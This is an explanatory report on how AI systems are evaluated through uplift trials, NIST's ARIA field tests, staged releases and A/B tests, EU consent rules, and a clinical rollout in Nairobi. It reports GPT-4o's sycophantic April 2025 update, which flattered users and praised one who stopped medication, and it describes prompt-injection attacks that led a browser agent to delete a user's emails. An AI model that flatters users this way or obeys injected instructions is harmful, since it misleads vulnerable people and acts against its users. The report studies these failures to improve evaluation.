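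The researchers do not trust these figures, because many developers were no longer willing to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 without it. The trial thus lost the people and tasks for which AI probably saved the most time, so the true reduction is likely to be larger. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put off more developers. Some developers ran several AI agents at once and found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

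METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot that avoids these problems by giving everyone an AI model and the same task. Participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a program that fine-tunes (further trains) an existing model. METR randomly assigned them either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. This design shows how much better one model is than another, but not how people would do without AI. Speeding up a program is also unusually easy work to score.

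Even an accurate measure of speed may exaggerate the benefit of AI. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. For example, a researcher might use AI to build a data display in an hour instead of days, even though the project hardly needs it. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly the developers in the first trial had misjudged their speed.

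### Threats to validity

Running a good uplift study takes months, and AI systems and their users change in the meantime. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running such studies in fields including biosecurity, cybersecurity and education. The interviews, held in July and August 2025, covered 16 studies with a median of 110 participants.

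Several practitioners worried that the model might change during a study. A company can alter a model, its standing instructions or its filters without announcing it. One practitioner preparing a cybersecurity study noticed that a model had begun to refuse more requests, though its name had not changed. If a change reaches only some of the AI group, its members are in effect testing different products. If it reaches everyone in the group at once, the comparison with the other group stays fair, but the result describes a mixture of systems. This happened in the biology trial, where the AI group gained access to GPT-5 on 7 August and to Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the end. Researchers could avoid the problem if companies guaranteed them a fixed version for the length of a study.

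Another threat is that people in the comparison group may use AI tools on their own. A patient who doesn't receive an experimental drug usually can't get it elsewhere, as one practitioner pointed out, but almost anyone can open a chatbot. Suppose that 40% of people succeed at a task with AI and 20% without it, and that a quarter of the comparison group secretly use AI. If it helps them as much as it helps the AI group, the comparison group's success rate rises to 0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 40% = 25%, and the measured uplift falls from 20 points to 15. More generally, if a share c of the comparison group uses AI, the measured uplift is (1 − c)(p₁ − p₀), where p₁ and p₀ are the success rates with and without AI.

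Hong and colleagues blocked chatbots and AI search summaries on the laptops they issued. In a final survey, four of the 76 people in the internet group admitted they had still used AI occasionally, but excluding them did not change the conclusions. Researchers can encourage participants to admit this by promising not to penalise them. Paying participants for success makes a test more realistic when real users would be strongly motivated, but it also gives the comparison group a reason to cheat.

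Even when nobody cheats, researchers have to decide which tools "without AI" rules out. Programmers had code completion before they had chatbots, so a trial of a coding assistant measures its advantage over whatever tools the comparison group can still use. Two studies of the same assistant can find different uplifts just because they allowed different tools.

Participants' skill with AI can also affect the results. A practitioner at an AI company expected little uplift among people who had never used a chatbot, but thought they might succeed after six months of practice. Researchers can train everyone beforehand, as Hong and colleagues did for four hours, or measure participants' skill and make sure both groups have a similar mix. Neither method shows how well people will do after using AI every day for years. The right participants can also be hard to recruit. One team studied law students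 because practising lawyers cost too much, and researchers who study misuse have to use volunteers in place of criminals.

All of this makes results become outdated quickly. Developers can rerun a benchmark on a new model in hours, but researchers must recruit new participants to repeat an uplift study. One practitioner complained that people confuse how well users perform with a model today and how well they would perform several years after its release, once they have learned to use it better. A trial directly measures only current performance, but a company deciding whether to release a model needs to know how well users will perform later.

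Comparing each model with its predecessor, as in METR's pilot, keeps the comparison up to date but can hide the total change. If five successive models each raised the success rate by a fifth, each increase would look modest, but together they would make success about 2.5 times as likely as before the first model (1.2⁵ ≈ 2.5).

A finding of no uplift also applies only to the route the researchers tested. Paskov and colleagues quote a practitioner who warns that an attacker may have other ways to reach the same goal. The biology trial, for example, gave participants a fully equipped laboratory and its materials, so it could not show whether AI would help someone set one up.

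### NIST's simulated field test

In a simulated field test, researchers ask people to use an application much as they would at home, then study the conversations and ask the users what they thought. ARIA 0.1 (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), the NIST pilot in which a travel planner and a meal planner received such different scores, included such a test. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues report that five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot.

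The pilot had three scenarios, each a harmless stand-in for a more serious risk. Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues (2024), in *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan*, explain what they were meant to represent:

- In TV Spoilers, an application had to discuss a series without revealing what happens after a chosen episode. This represented the protection of dangerous information, such as information about biological materials.
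- In Meal Planner, it had to respect diets and allergies, which represented the risk that a system serves some groups of people worse than others.
- In Pathfinder, it had to give accurate travel advice, which represented the risk that a system confidently states falsehoods.

The three levels of testing were model testing with pre-set prompts, red teaming, and field testing with ordinary users. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) drew on questionnaires from 51 red teamers and 19 field testers.

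NIST combined the evidence in a measure called the Contextual Robustness Index (CoRIx). Annotators read the dialogues and answered set questions, such as whether the application had broken a rule or given outdated or unnecessary information. The testers filled in questionnaires. Field testers, for instance, rated the application on seven-point scales from unhelpful to helpful and from inaccurate to accurate. NIST converted all the answers to the pilot's 0-to-10 risk scale, so the midpoint of a seven-point scale became 5.

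For each level, NIST then averaged two scores, one from the annotators' answers and one from the testers' answers. Model testing had no human testers, so its score came from annotators alone. The overall score is the highest of the three level scores, so good results at two levels cannot hide a bad one at the third. Greenberg and colleagues present the calculation as a tree, so a reader can trace the overall score back to individual answers.

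### TV Spoilers at three levels

The scripted test of TV Spoilers had three prompts about the sitcom *Friends*. The first was a request for the plot without spoilers beyond the 22nd episode of season four. The others were questions about the love interests of Chandler and of Monica, who get together shortly after that episode. Red teamers tried to make the application reveal plot twists or withhold harmless information, because NIST counts both as breaches. Field testers asked about any series they chose and said what they did not want to know.

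For the application that NIST uses as its example, the levels gave these scores:

| Measure (0 is best, 10 is worst) | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-breaking, according to annotators | 5.00 | 5.40 | 3.26 |
| All annotators' answers | 2.29 | 3.75 | 3.58 |
| Testers' own answers | None | 3.34 | 5.00 |
| Score for the level | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |

Field testing produced the worst score of any level, nearly twice that of the scripted prompts, although annotators judged that the application broke its rules least often there. The questionnaires explain the difference. Field testers found the application mediocre, giving it 5.00 for helpfulness, completeness and satisfaction, but mostly did not think it had revealed spoilers, for which it scored 0.0, the best possible score.

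The testers seem to have missed some rule-breaking, since annotators gave the same sessions a score of 3.26 for it. People who have not seen a series may not recognise a spoiler. If the application held back harmless information, annotators would have recorded a broken rule, while the tester would have seen only an incomplete answer. Annotators had difficulty too, and in 111 of their 741 initial judgements across the whole pilot they could not decide whether an application had broken a rule.

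The choice of average also affects which level looks worst. In field testing, NIST took the median of the testers' five scores (5.00, 1.67, 5.00, 5.00 and 0.0), which is 5.00. Using the mean, 3.33, would lower the field-testing score to 3.46, below the red-teaming score. Greenberg and colleagues advise against ranking models by the pilot's scores, which have no measure of uncertainty.

With the meal planner, the scripted prompts gave the worst result. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that users may have missed problems that annotators saw, that the model may handle isolated scripted prompts poorly, or that the prompts may not resemble the way people plan meals. NIST could narrow this down by sending the field testers' own messages to the application as isolated prompts. If the answers were still poor, the cause would be the isolated format, and if they were good, it would probably be the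 original prompts.

NIST published a planning manual in September 2026 for evaluations in the style of ARIA.

### Variation among users

The Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), a project based at Virginia State University, aims to run such tests with thousands of people. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) describes its plans for a "testing sandbox", in which people recruited online work through realistic tasks with commercial AI systems. Software records how many steps they take, whether they override the system's advice and whether they go back to their old way of working. Participants also report where they became confused or gave up. A scripted chatbot runs through the same scenarios, and human reviewers and a language model sort all the results into the same categories. Differences between the participants' results and the chatbot's should show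 what scripted tests miss.

Schwartz and Waters give the example of a transport company that wants to know which parts of planning routes and notifying customers it can leave to AI, and where dispatchers still need to check the output. An average score would not help it much. Suppose a system makes errors in 11% of its answers. If the company finds that experienced dispatchers catch nearly all of these errors while new ones pass them on to passengers, it knows whom to train and whose work to check.

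The core of the case for FRAME is what Schwartz and Waters call *user entropy*, the variety in how people phrase requests, adapt their work and interpret answers. They argue that benchmarks treat this variety as noise to remove, although it can determine whether a system is useful in practice. The TV Spoilers results partly support this argument, since the scripted prompts did not reveal that users would find the application mediocre.

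But some of the variation is noise. A participant may be tired or misread the instructions, and a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Before treating a difference between users as a finding, researchers need to replicate it, either with the same people on another day or with a new group of similar people. Running the scripted chatbot repeatedly would show how much the model's answers vary when the user's messages stay the same.

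Large differences in use may also matter little. In the biology trial, some participants with access to AI hardly used it, while others used up to 1.4 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. Heavier users were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. FRAME's larger panels would be better able to detect such relationships, but Schwartz and Waters describe a plan that has no results yet.

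### What paid testers cannot reveal

Assigned tasks leave little room for off-label uses. ARIA partly allowed for this by giving field testers a "free play" session on a topic of their choice before each scenario. The instructions suggested a hobby or something they were curious about, and few people would then tell a government agency's chatbot about their debts or their marriage, as they might tell a chatbot at home.

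Paid testers also have little at stake. NIST asked them how likely they were to cook the meal or take the trip that an application had recommended, but no one had to do it. In real use, someone with a severe nut allergy might check a recipe line by line while a tired parent might not check it at all, and asking about intentions cannot show who would eat something harmful as a result.

Payment also hides whether people want to use a system. A paid tester finishes a tedious session because it is part of the job, while an ordinary user would close the app. In METR's second trial, by contrast, developers turned down $50 an hour because they did not want to work without AI. Their refusal made the estimate of time saved unreliable, but it may be better evidence of how much they valued the tools than the estimate is.

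Volunteers in misuse studies differ from attackers in motive and persistence. A student in a laboratory trial stops after eight weeks, while a determined attacker could continue for a year, recruit a trained accomplice or try a different method. But the attacker, unlike the student, may have to find equipment and avoid the police, so a volunteer's success rate could be higher or lower than an attacker's.

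Short tests also miss habits that form over time. In the first week, someone may check every route a travel planner suggests, but by the tenth they may have stopped checking. The ARIA applications could adapt to a user only within a session, and Schwartz and colleagues left modelling users over longer periods to future evaluations.

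## Staged release to real users

A staged release avoids some weaknesses of paid tests because its participants already use the product for their own reasons. Software engineers have long released new versions in stages to catch crashes before they reach everyone, but a faulty language model seldom crashes. In *Safe Evaluation and Rollout of AI Models*, a talk about Microsoft's Azure Copilot, Burns (2025) explained that engineers can rarely classify a new model as simply "working" or "broken". It makes some answers better and others worse, so they have to compare results across many users before deciding whether to withdraw it.

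### The steps of a release

Employees usually try a new system first. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes "vibe checks", in which the company's specialists in model behaviour talk at length with each new model. These testers give opinions rather than scores, and they know the company's rules for the model far better than customers do.

The next stage is often a release to invited outsiders, many of them red teamers. In early 2025, the safety tests that could stop an OpenAI launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI used tests of the model's own misbehaviour, such as deception, mainly to track progress.

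In an alpha or beta test, ordinary users volunteer to try an unfinished version of a system (the alpha is earlier and rougher). The developer collects their comments, error reports and usage records. Volunteers tend to be enthusiasts, so they may forgive faults that would annoy other people.

Random assignment in an A/B test removes that bias. OpenAI compares the two groups' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between replies shown side by side, and how they use the product. Users typically don't know they are in a test, so their expectations can't distort the results the way they may have in the French trial of personal conversations with AI.

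If the results are good, the company releases the new version to everyone, often over a day or more so that engineers can stop partway. It then watches usage and complaints. If something goes wrong, it can roll back to an earlier version. A quicker but weaker remedy is to change the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation.

The developer normally decides at each step whether to continue the release. It also chooses what to measure and what results would justify stopping, and it seldom publishes either in advance.

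### Limiting the model or its users

OpenAI's GPT-2, a language model announced in February 2019, is an early example of staged release in AI. The company feared that people would use it to produce disinformation and spam, so it first published only a small version, with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Larger versions followed in May and August. OpenAI released the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November, after reporting that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Between releases, outside partners studied how convincing readers found the text and how well software could detect it.

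Anyone could download each version, so OpenAI limited the size of the model, not the number of users. It could not have taken a version back, and it could not control the timing for long, because two computer science graduates published their own full-size model that August.

More recent releases have limited who can use the system. In August 2025, Anthropic offered 1,000 subscribers to its most expensive plan a browser agent, a program that clicks and types on websites for its user. Anthropic's staff had already used early versions to schedule meetings and file expense reports. *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, published by Anthropic, identifies the main danger as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions for the agent in a web page or email. In one test, the agent followed instructions in a message and deleted a user's emails.

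Anthropic had tried 123 such attacks before the pilot. They succeeded 23.6% of the time without special safeguards and 11.2% with them. The lower rate would still be alarming in a product for everyone, but the company limited the possible damage. It blocked banking sites and other risky categories, made the agent ask before purchases, and sought testers whose computers held nothing critical. These precautions also made the pilot less realistic, since attackers would most like to reach people with sensitive accounts.

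Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* announced the release to all paying users in 2026. By then the company was training its models on a growing library of attacks, including some it had found by monitoring real use. In a newer and harder test without extra safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.6% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, and 3.8% of the time against its successor Opus 5. With filters that screened web pages and checked each action, no attacks succeeded against Opus 5 and 0.3% succeeded against another model, Fable 5. These figures come from deliberate attacks in tests, so they don't measure how often real users encounter an attack or lose something to one.

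Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview for a different reason, which was the model's unusual skill at finding security holes in software. In April 2026, it gave the model to nearly 50 partners, and it later invited about 150 more organisations, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. Amazon's cloud business offered the model only to approved customers. It gave priority to companies critical to the internet and maintainers of open-source software, so that they could repair their code before others had similar tools, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026). Willison (2026) supported the restriction in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. The model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including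 some in every major operating system and web browser.

A release of this kind gives defenders time, but it provides little evidence about misuse. Organisations that pass a background check are the least likely to attack anyone, so a year without attacks by them would not show that a wider release is safe.

Developers usually decide for themselves who can use their models, but export controls led Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 in June 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* records that the company restored access for some American organisations after the US government approved.

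### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered users and encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive plans. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists examples that users reported. In one, a user told ChatGPT about stopping medication and hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth.

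The sycophancy came from how the update was trained. OpenAI has a model write replies, scores them with several reward signals (for correctness, safety and so on), and adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. ChatGPT's memory of past conversations also made the effects worse in some cases.

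The update's scores on fixed sets of prompts were generally good, and the small group who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI's pre-launch tests did not include one for sycophancy, so it had to weigh the good results against the testers' vague unease, and it decided to rely on the results.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds details from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI had tested several candidates, and users preferred the replies of one called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to praise the user. According to three employees, the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI gives a milder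 account, in which testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and some were more concerned about tone and style.

Users began complaining at once. One user asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT said the idea had potential. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided that the update was a failure. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it started a full rollback that took about 24 hours.

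Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI rolled back to a version from late March that was also sycophantic, because an older one would have lost recent gains in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic.

### Why the A/B test favoured a faulty model

The A/B test measured whether users approved of the model, and the model's fault was that it sought approval too much. A simple equation shows the difficulty. Suppose that a user's approval of a reply, A, is the sum of how much the reply helps, q, and how pleasantly it flatters, f:

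A = q + f

If an update lowers q by 1 point and raises f by 3, approval rises by 2 points, so the worse version wins. Testing with more people would not help, because it would only measure the 2-point rise more precisely. To find the fault, OpenAI would have needed a separate measure of q or f, such as a classifier that counts flattering replies.

User approval was also part of the training reward, so the reward and the test both depended on whether users liked the replies. A test can catch a model that has learned to exploit its reward only if it measures something the reward leaves out. The rate at which users return each day is a similarly flawed measure, because people may come back when a chatbot is useful or when they are becoming dependent on it, and the company would count both as success.

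The public noticed the flattery within two days, although the test group had not. People who got the public release could compare strange replies online, and Altman had announced that the model's personality had changed. Someone in an A/B test sees a few gushing replies, doesn't know that they are new and has nobody to compare them with. Some of the test users may have disliked the flattery too, but an average rating would not have shown why.

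Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust automated tests and A/B results over its expert testers. The testers were right in this case, but nobody outside the company knows how often they feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be harmless. If they do so half the time, letting them stop any launch would block many improvements. OpenAI could find out how reliable their unease is by having them write down a specific prediction before each launch and checking it afterwards.

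### What OpenAI promised and what it did

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, add tests for sycophancy, improve its A/B tests, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. It planned to add an opt-in alpha phase "in some cases".

In a brief three months later, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published only general summaries of its fixes and had not arranged an independent check of them. Georgetown Law also asked who had approved the April update and what score would have stopped it.

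OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) shows that the company kept its promise to measure sycophancy. On a set of prompts likely to provoke it, the standard GPT-5 model scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In a random sample of replies from early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common with GPT-5 among free users and 75% less common among paying users. These relative figures don't show how many sycophantic replies remained.

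Another reason for caution is that OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward in training GPT-5. If a similar grader also scored the tests, the model may partly have learned to satisfy the grader, as its predecessor had learned to satisfy users. The fall in sycophancy in real conversations is better evidence than the score on prepared prompts, but it also depends on how the company defined and detected sycophancy.

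In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes work with more than 170 mental health experts and a 65–80% drop in replies that fell short of the company's standards for conversations with people in distress.

It is harder to tell whether a bad result would now stop a launch. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a model that some users found cold, which suggests it was willing to lose some approval. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Anyone deciding on a launch under such a goal has a reason to care a lot about whether users return each day.

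### The arithmetic of rare harms

Even a developer who measures the right thing may test too few people. Suppose that a pilot has n users and none of them comes to harm. If the true rate of harm is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with it, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If none of the n users in a large pilot is harmed, the upper 95% confidence limit on the rate of harm is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A pilot with 1,000 users and no harm can therefore rule out only rates above about 0.3%.

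OpenAI has estimated from usage records that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. A one-week pilot with 1,000 similar users would have about a 50% chance (1 − 0.9993¹⁰⁰⁰) of including at least one such person. It would need about 4,300 users for a 95% chance.

To learn whether the new version causes such cases, the developer has to compare two groups. If p₁ is the rate with the old version and p₂ the rate with the new one, each group needs about this many people:

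n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The number 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, in a test that looks for changes in either direction, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. To detect a doubling from 0.07% to 0.14%, the developer needs about 34,000 people in each group, and would expect 24 cases in one and 48 in the other. Smaller changes require far more people:

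| Aim, for a sign seen in 0.07% of users | Users needed |
|---|---|
| An even chance of seeing one case | About 1,000 |
| A 95% chance of seeing one case | About 4,300 |
| Detecting a doubling | About 34,000 per group |
| Detecting a rise of a quarter | About 400,000 per group |

In a service with 500 million weekly users, a 25% rise would mean almost 90,000 more people with such signs each week. The same service could easily put 400,000 people in each group, since each group would be less than 0.1% of its users. Small companies and limited pilots cannot do this. Anthropic's browser pilot, with 1,000 users, could reveal common problems but had little chance of measuring a change in a rare one.

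These numbers hold only if the developer searches for cases, detects every one, and never mistakes an ordinary conversation for one. In spring 2025, OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, so an A/B test of any size would have counted no cases.

Looking for many signs at once creates the opposite problem, false alarms. If a developer checks 20 unrelated signs and the new version affects none of them, there is a 64% chance that at least one will cross the usual 5% threshold (1 − 0.95²⁰). A stricter threshold reduces false alarms, but the test then needs even more people.

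### Harms that take longer than the test

Adding users to a test does not make up for running it too briefly. A one-week test will miss a harm that appears only after a month of daily use, whether the test has a thousand users or ten million.

A short test can favour the more harmful version. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the appeal of warm chatbots faded over the month while users' attachment to them grew, so an A/B test in the first week would have measured the warm version when its appeal was highest and attachment was lowest. OpenAI similarly explained its April mistake by saying it had focused too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

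Developers also replace models quickly. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year in ChatGPT, or about one every ten weeks. A three-month test of one version would usually have ended after the next one was released.

One remedy is a holdback group, a small random share of users who keep the old version for months after everyone else has changed. The developer can then compare the two groups and survey both about sleep, work and friendships, which do not appear in usage records. But the company must keep an old model running, and if the new one is safer, the holdback group goes without the improvement. The comparison also becomes harder to interpret as the main group receives further updates, because any difference reflects their combined effect.

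### Consent to live experiments

People in an A/B test have usually agreed to it only by accepting the terms of service, which few users read. Researchers running a clinical trial must explain its purpose and risks, ask each person to take part, and let anyone leave. People disagree about which standard should apply when a company experiments on its customers.

A Facebook experiment drew wide attention to the question of whether users have consented to such tests. For one week in January 2012, Facebook reduced the number of positive or negative posts in the news feeds of 689,003 users to see whether emotions spread between people. Those who saw fewer positive posts then used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own. When Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published the results in 2014, they argued that users had consented by accepting Facebook's data policy. Many readers were outraged,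 and the journal printed an expression of concern that people may not have been able to give informed consent or opt out.

In 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments, without telling anyone, on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Some of the accounts posed as a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor, and some comments drew on guesses about a reader's age, sex and politics based on that person's earlier posts. The researchers argued that asking for consent would have made the test unrealistic and that they had checked every comment for harm. The forum's moderators replied that its rules forbade undisclosed AI and that its members had not come there to be research subjects. After the protests, the researchers decided not to publish. The forum's members had not chosen to talk to an AI, unlike the people in an A/B test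 of ChatGPT.

The main argument for A/B tests without individual consent is that companies are already allowed to change a product for everyone without asking. The bioethicist Michelle Meyer describes an "A/B illusion", in which people object to comparing two versions although they would accept either one if a company imposed it. OpenAI's April 2025 update illustrates her point. The company gave the sycophantic model to a small share of users in the A/B test and then to hundreds of millions at launch, without asking either group. If the law required consent only for tests, a company could avoid asking for it by launching without a test.

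This argument is weaker when the company has a specific reason to expect harm. Testing a warmer manner on people who may be suicidal is different from testing two button colours, and someone in distress can't leave a test they don't know about. A larger test also exposes more people. If the new version doubled the rate in the earlier example, about 24 more people would show signs of psychosis or mania in a test large enough to detect the increase.

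If a company asked every user for permission, only volunteers would take part, which would bring back the same bias. It could instead invite all its users to join a standing panel for experiments, exclude children, stop a test once a harm passed a preset limit, and tell people afterwards which version they had used. OpenAI's critics have raised the last point, with Georgetown Law asking how OpenAI had informed the people who received the April update that their conversations raised safety concerns.

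### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act requires informed consent for some live tests of AI. Its heaviest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that select job applicants, grade exams or control medical devices. Articles 57 to 61 set out how companies may test systems before they sell them.

Articles 57 to 59 cover regulatory sandboxes, in which a company develops and tests a system for a limited time under a regulator's supervision, following a plan they have both agreed on. Article 58 sets out how sandboxes operate, and Article 59 allows some reuse of personal data in them for public-interest projects. Each member state originally had to have a sandbox by 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the deadline to 2 August 2027.

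Article 60 of the EU AI Act covers tests of high-risk systems in real conditions outside a sandbox. The company must submit a plan to the national authority and register the test. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the company may treat the plan as approved, unless national law forbids this. A test may last up to six months, and the company can extend it by up to another six if it notifies the authority first.

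*Article 61* of the EU AI Act requires the company to obtain each participant's informed consent before the test. The company must explain the test's purpose, length and possible inconvenience, and how to ask for the system's decisions to be reversed or disregarded. Participants may leave at any time without giving a reason. Police tests are exempt if asking for consent would make the test impossible and the test does not harm the people concerned.

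These testing rules have applied since 2 August 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, the 2026 amendments to them have applied since the same date. The amendments extended Article 60 to AI in products such as medical devices and toys. A new Article 60a lets member states allow similar tests of AI in vehicles, aircraft and machinery.

The requirements that high-risk systems must meet before sale apply only from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and exams, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then, a company can sell such a system without meeting them, so it has little reason to test it under Article 60 first.

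An A/B test like the one OpenAI ran in April 2025 would probably fall outside Articles 60 and 61. They cover tests of high-risk systems before they go on the market, while ChatGPT was already on the market and a general chatbot is not usually high-risk under the Act. These articles therefore require a European company to get informed consent before testing an unreleased hiring tool on 50 job applicants, but not before changing the personality of a chatbot that millions of people confide in.

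## Rollouts with measured outcomes in clinics and on roads

OpenAI judged its April 2025 update mainly by what users did inside ChatGPT. When AI takes over part of a clinician's or a driver's work, the organisation introducing it can also record what happens outside the system, such as whether patients recover or cars injure people.

### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year of supervised practice. Penda's AI Consult tool sends an officer's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal in the patient's electronic record. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer who heard an unusual sound in an infant's chest and sent the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. The officer credited the tool and said she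 would have missed the problem on any other day.

A single case cannot show how often the tool helps. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) measured the tool's effect while Penda was introducing it. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

Penda released a first version of the tool in February 2024. It gave feedback only when a clinician clicked a button. Penda's quality team checked 100 random cases and found no harmful advice, but a sample that small could rule out only rates of harmful advice above about 3%. Clinicians used the tool in about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice.

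The second version of AI Consult ran in the background and checked the notes each time a clinician finished a section. A red signal opened a pop-up that the clinician had to acknowledge, but the clinician could still disregard the advice. From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave this version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The study covered 20,589 visits with the tool and 18,990 without it. For the comparison group, the tool ran in "shadow mode", which recorded its warnings without showing them to anyone in the consulting room.

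To count errors, Korom and colleagues had 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, read the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. The doctors didn't know which clinicians had the tool. They scored history-taking, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error.

Two doctors scored the same visit in 1,387 cases, and they often disagreed. Korom and colleagues measured their agreement with a statistic called kappa:

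κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is how often two raters agree and pₑ is how often they would agree by chance, so kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On whether a visit contained an error, it was between 0.22 and 0.29. Random disagreement like this tends to hide a real difference between two groups, so it is unlikely to explain the reductions the study found:

| Kind of error | Reduction in the first month (95% interval) | Reduction in the main period (95% interval) |
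|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% (4.5 to 27.3) | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
| Tests | 13.8% (2.7 to 23.6) | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (−5.6 to 17.1) | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 4.3% (−3.0 to 11.1) | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

These are relative reductions. In absolute terms, AI Consult prevented about one treatment error per 14 visits during the main period. Together, the two figures imply that the doctors found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and just under 50% with it.

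### Getting clinicians to use the advice

In the first month, the reductions in diagnosis and treatment errors were too small to distinguish from zero. Penda used shadow mode to help explain this, and found that clinicians with AI Consult left a red warning unresolved in 35–40% of visits, about as often as colleagues who could not see the warnings.

Penda's staff watched clinicians at work in every clinic. They found that the tool had slowed down because many people were using it at once, and engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. Some clinicians also wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicine, when it was too late to change the prescription. From March, Penda arranged for respected colleagues to coach the others, and it showed each clinician who had the tool how their rate of unresolved warnings compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20%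 among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% in the comparison group.

A model's advice can prevent an error only if the clinician sees it in time and acts on it. If the study had ended after a month, readers might have concluded that GPT-4o knew too little medicine to help.

Penda did not randomise the coaching, so the evidence that coaching made the difference is weaker than the evidence for the tool and coaching together. A rough calculation from the intervals for treatment errors suggests that chance alone would produce a gap this large between the two periods about 7% of the time. Engineers were also still improving the tool during the first month.

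Some of the improvement may be better record-keeping, because the doctors judged each visit only from its notes. By the end, clinicians with AI Consult were writing notes of about 600 characters, compared with 490 in the other group. The median visit also took longer, at 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it.

### Effects on patients

Penda phones patients eight days after a visit. Among those who answered, 3.8% of the AI group and 4.3% of the comparison group were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.23). Only about 39% of patients answered. Whether patients sought help elsewhere was also a poor measure of the quality of their care. Those given an inappropriate medicine were less likely to do so than those given only appropriate ones (7.9% against 12.3%), perhaps because they had got the medicine they wanted.

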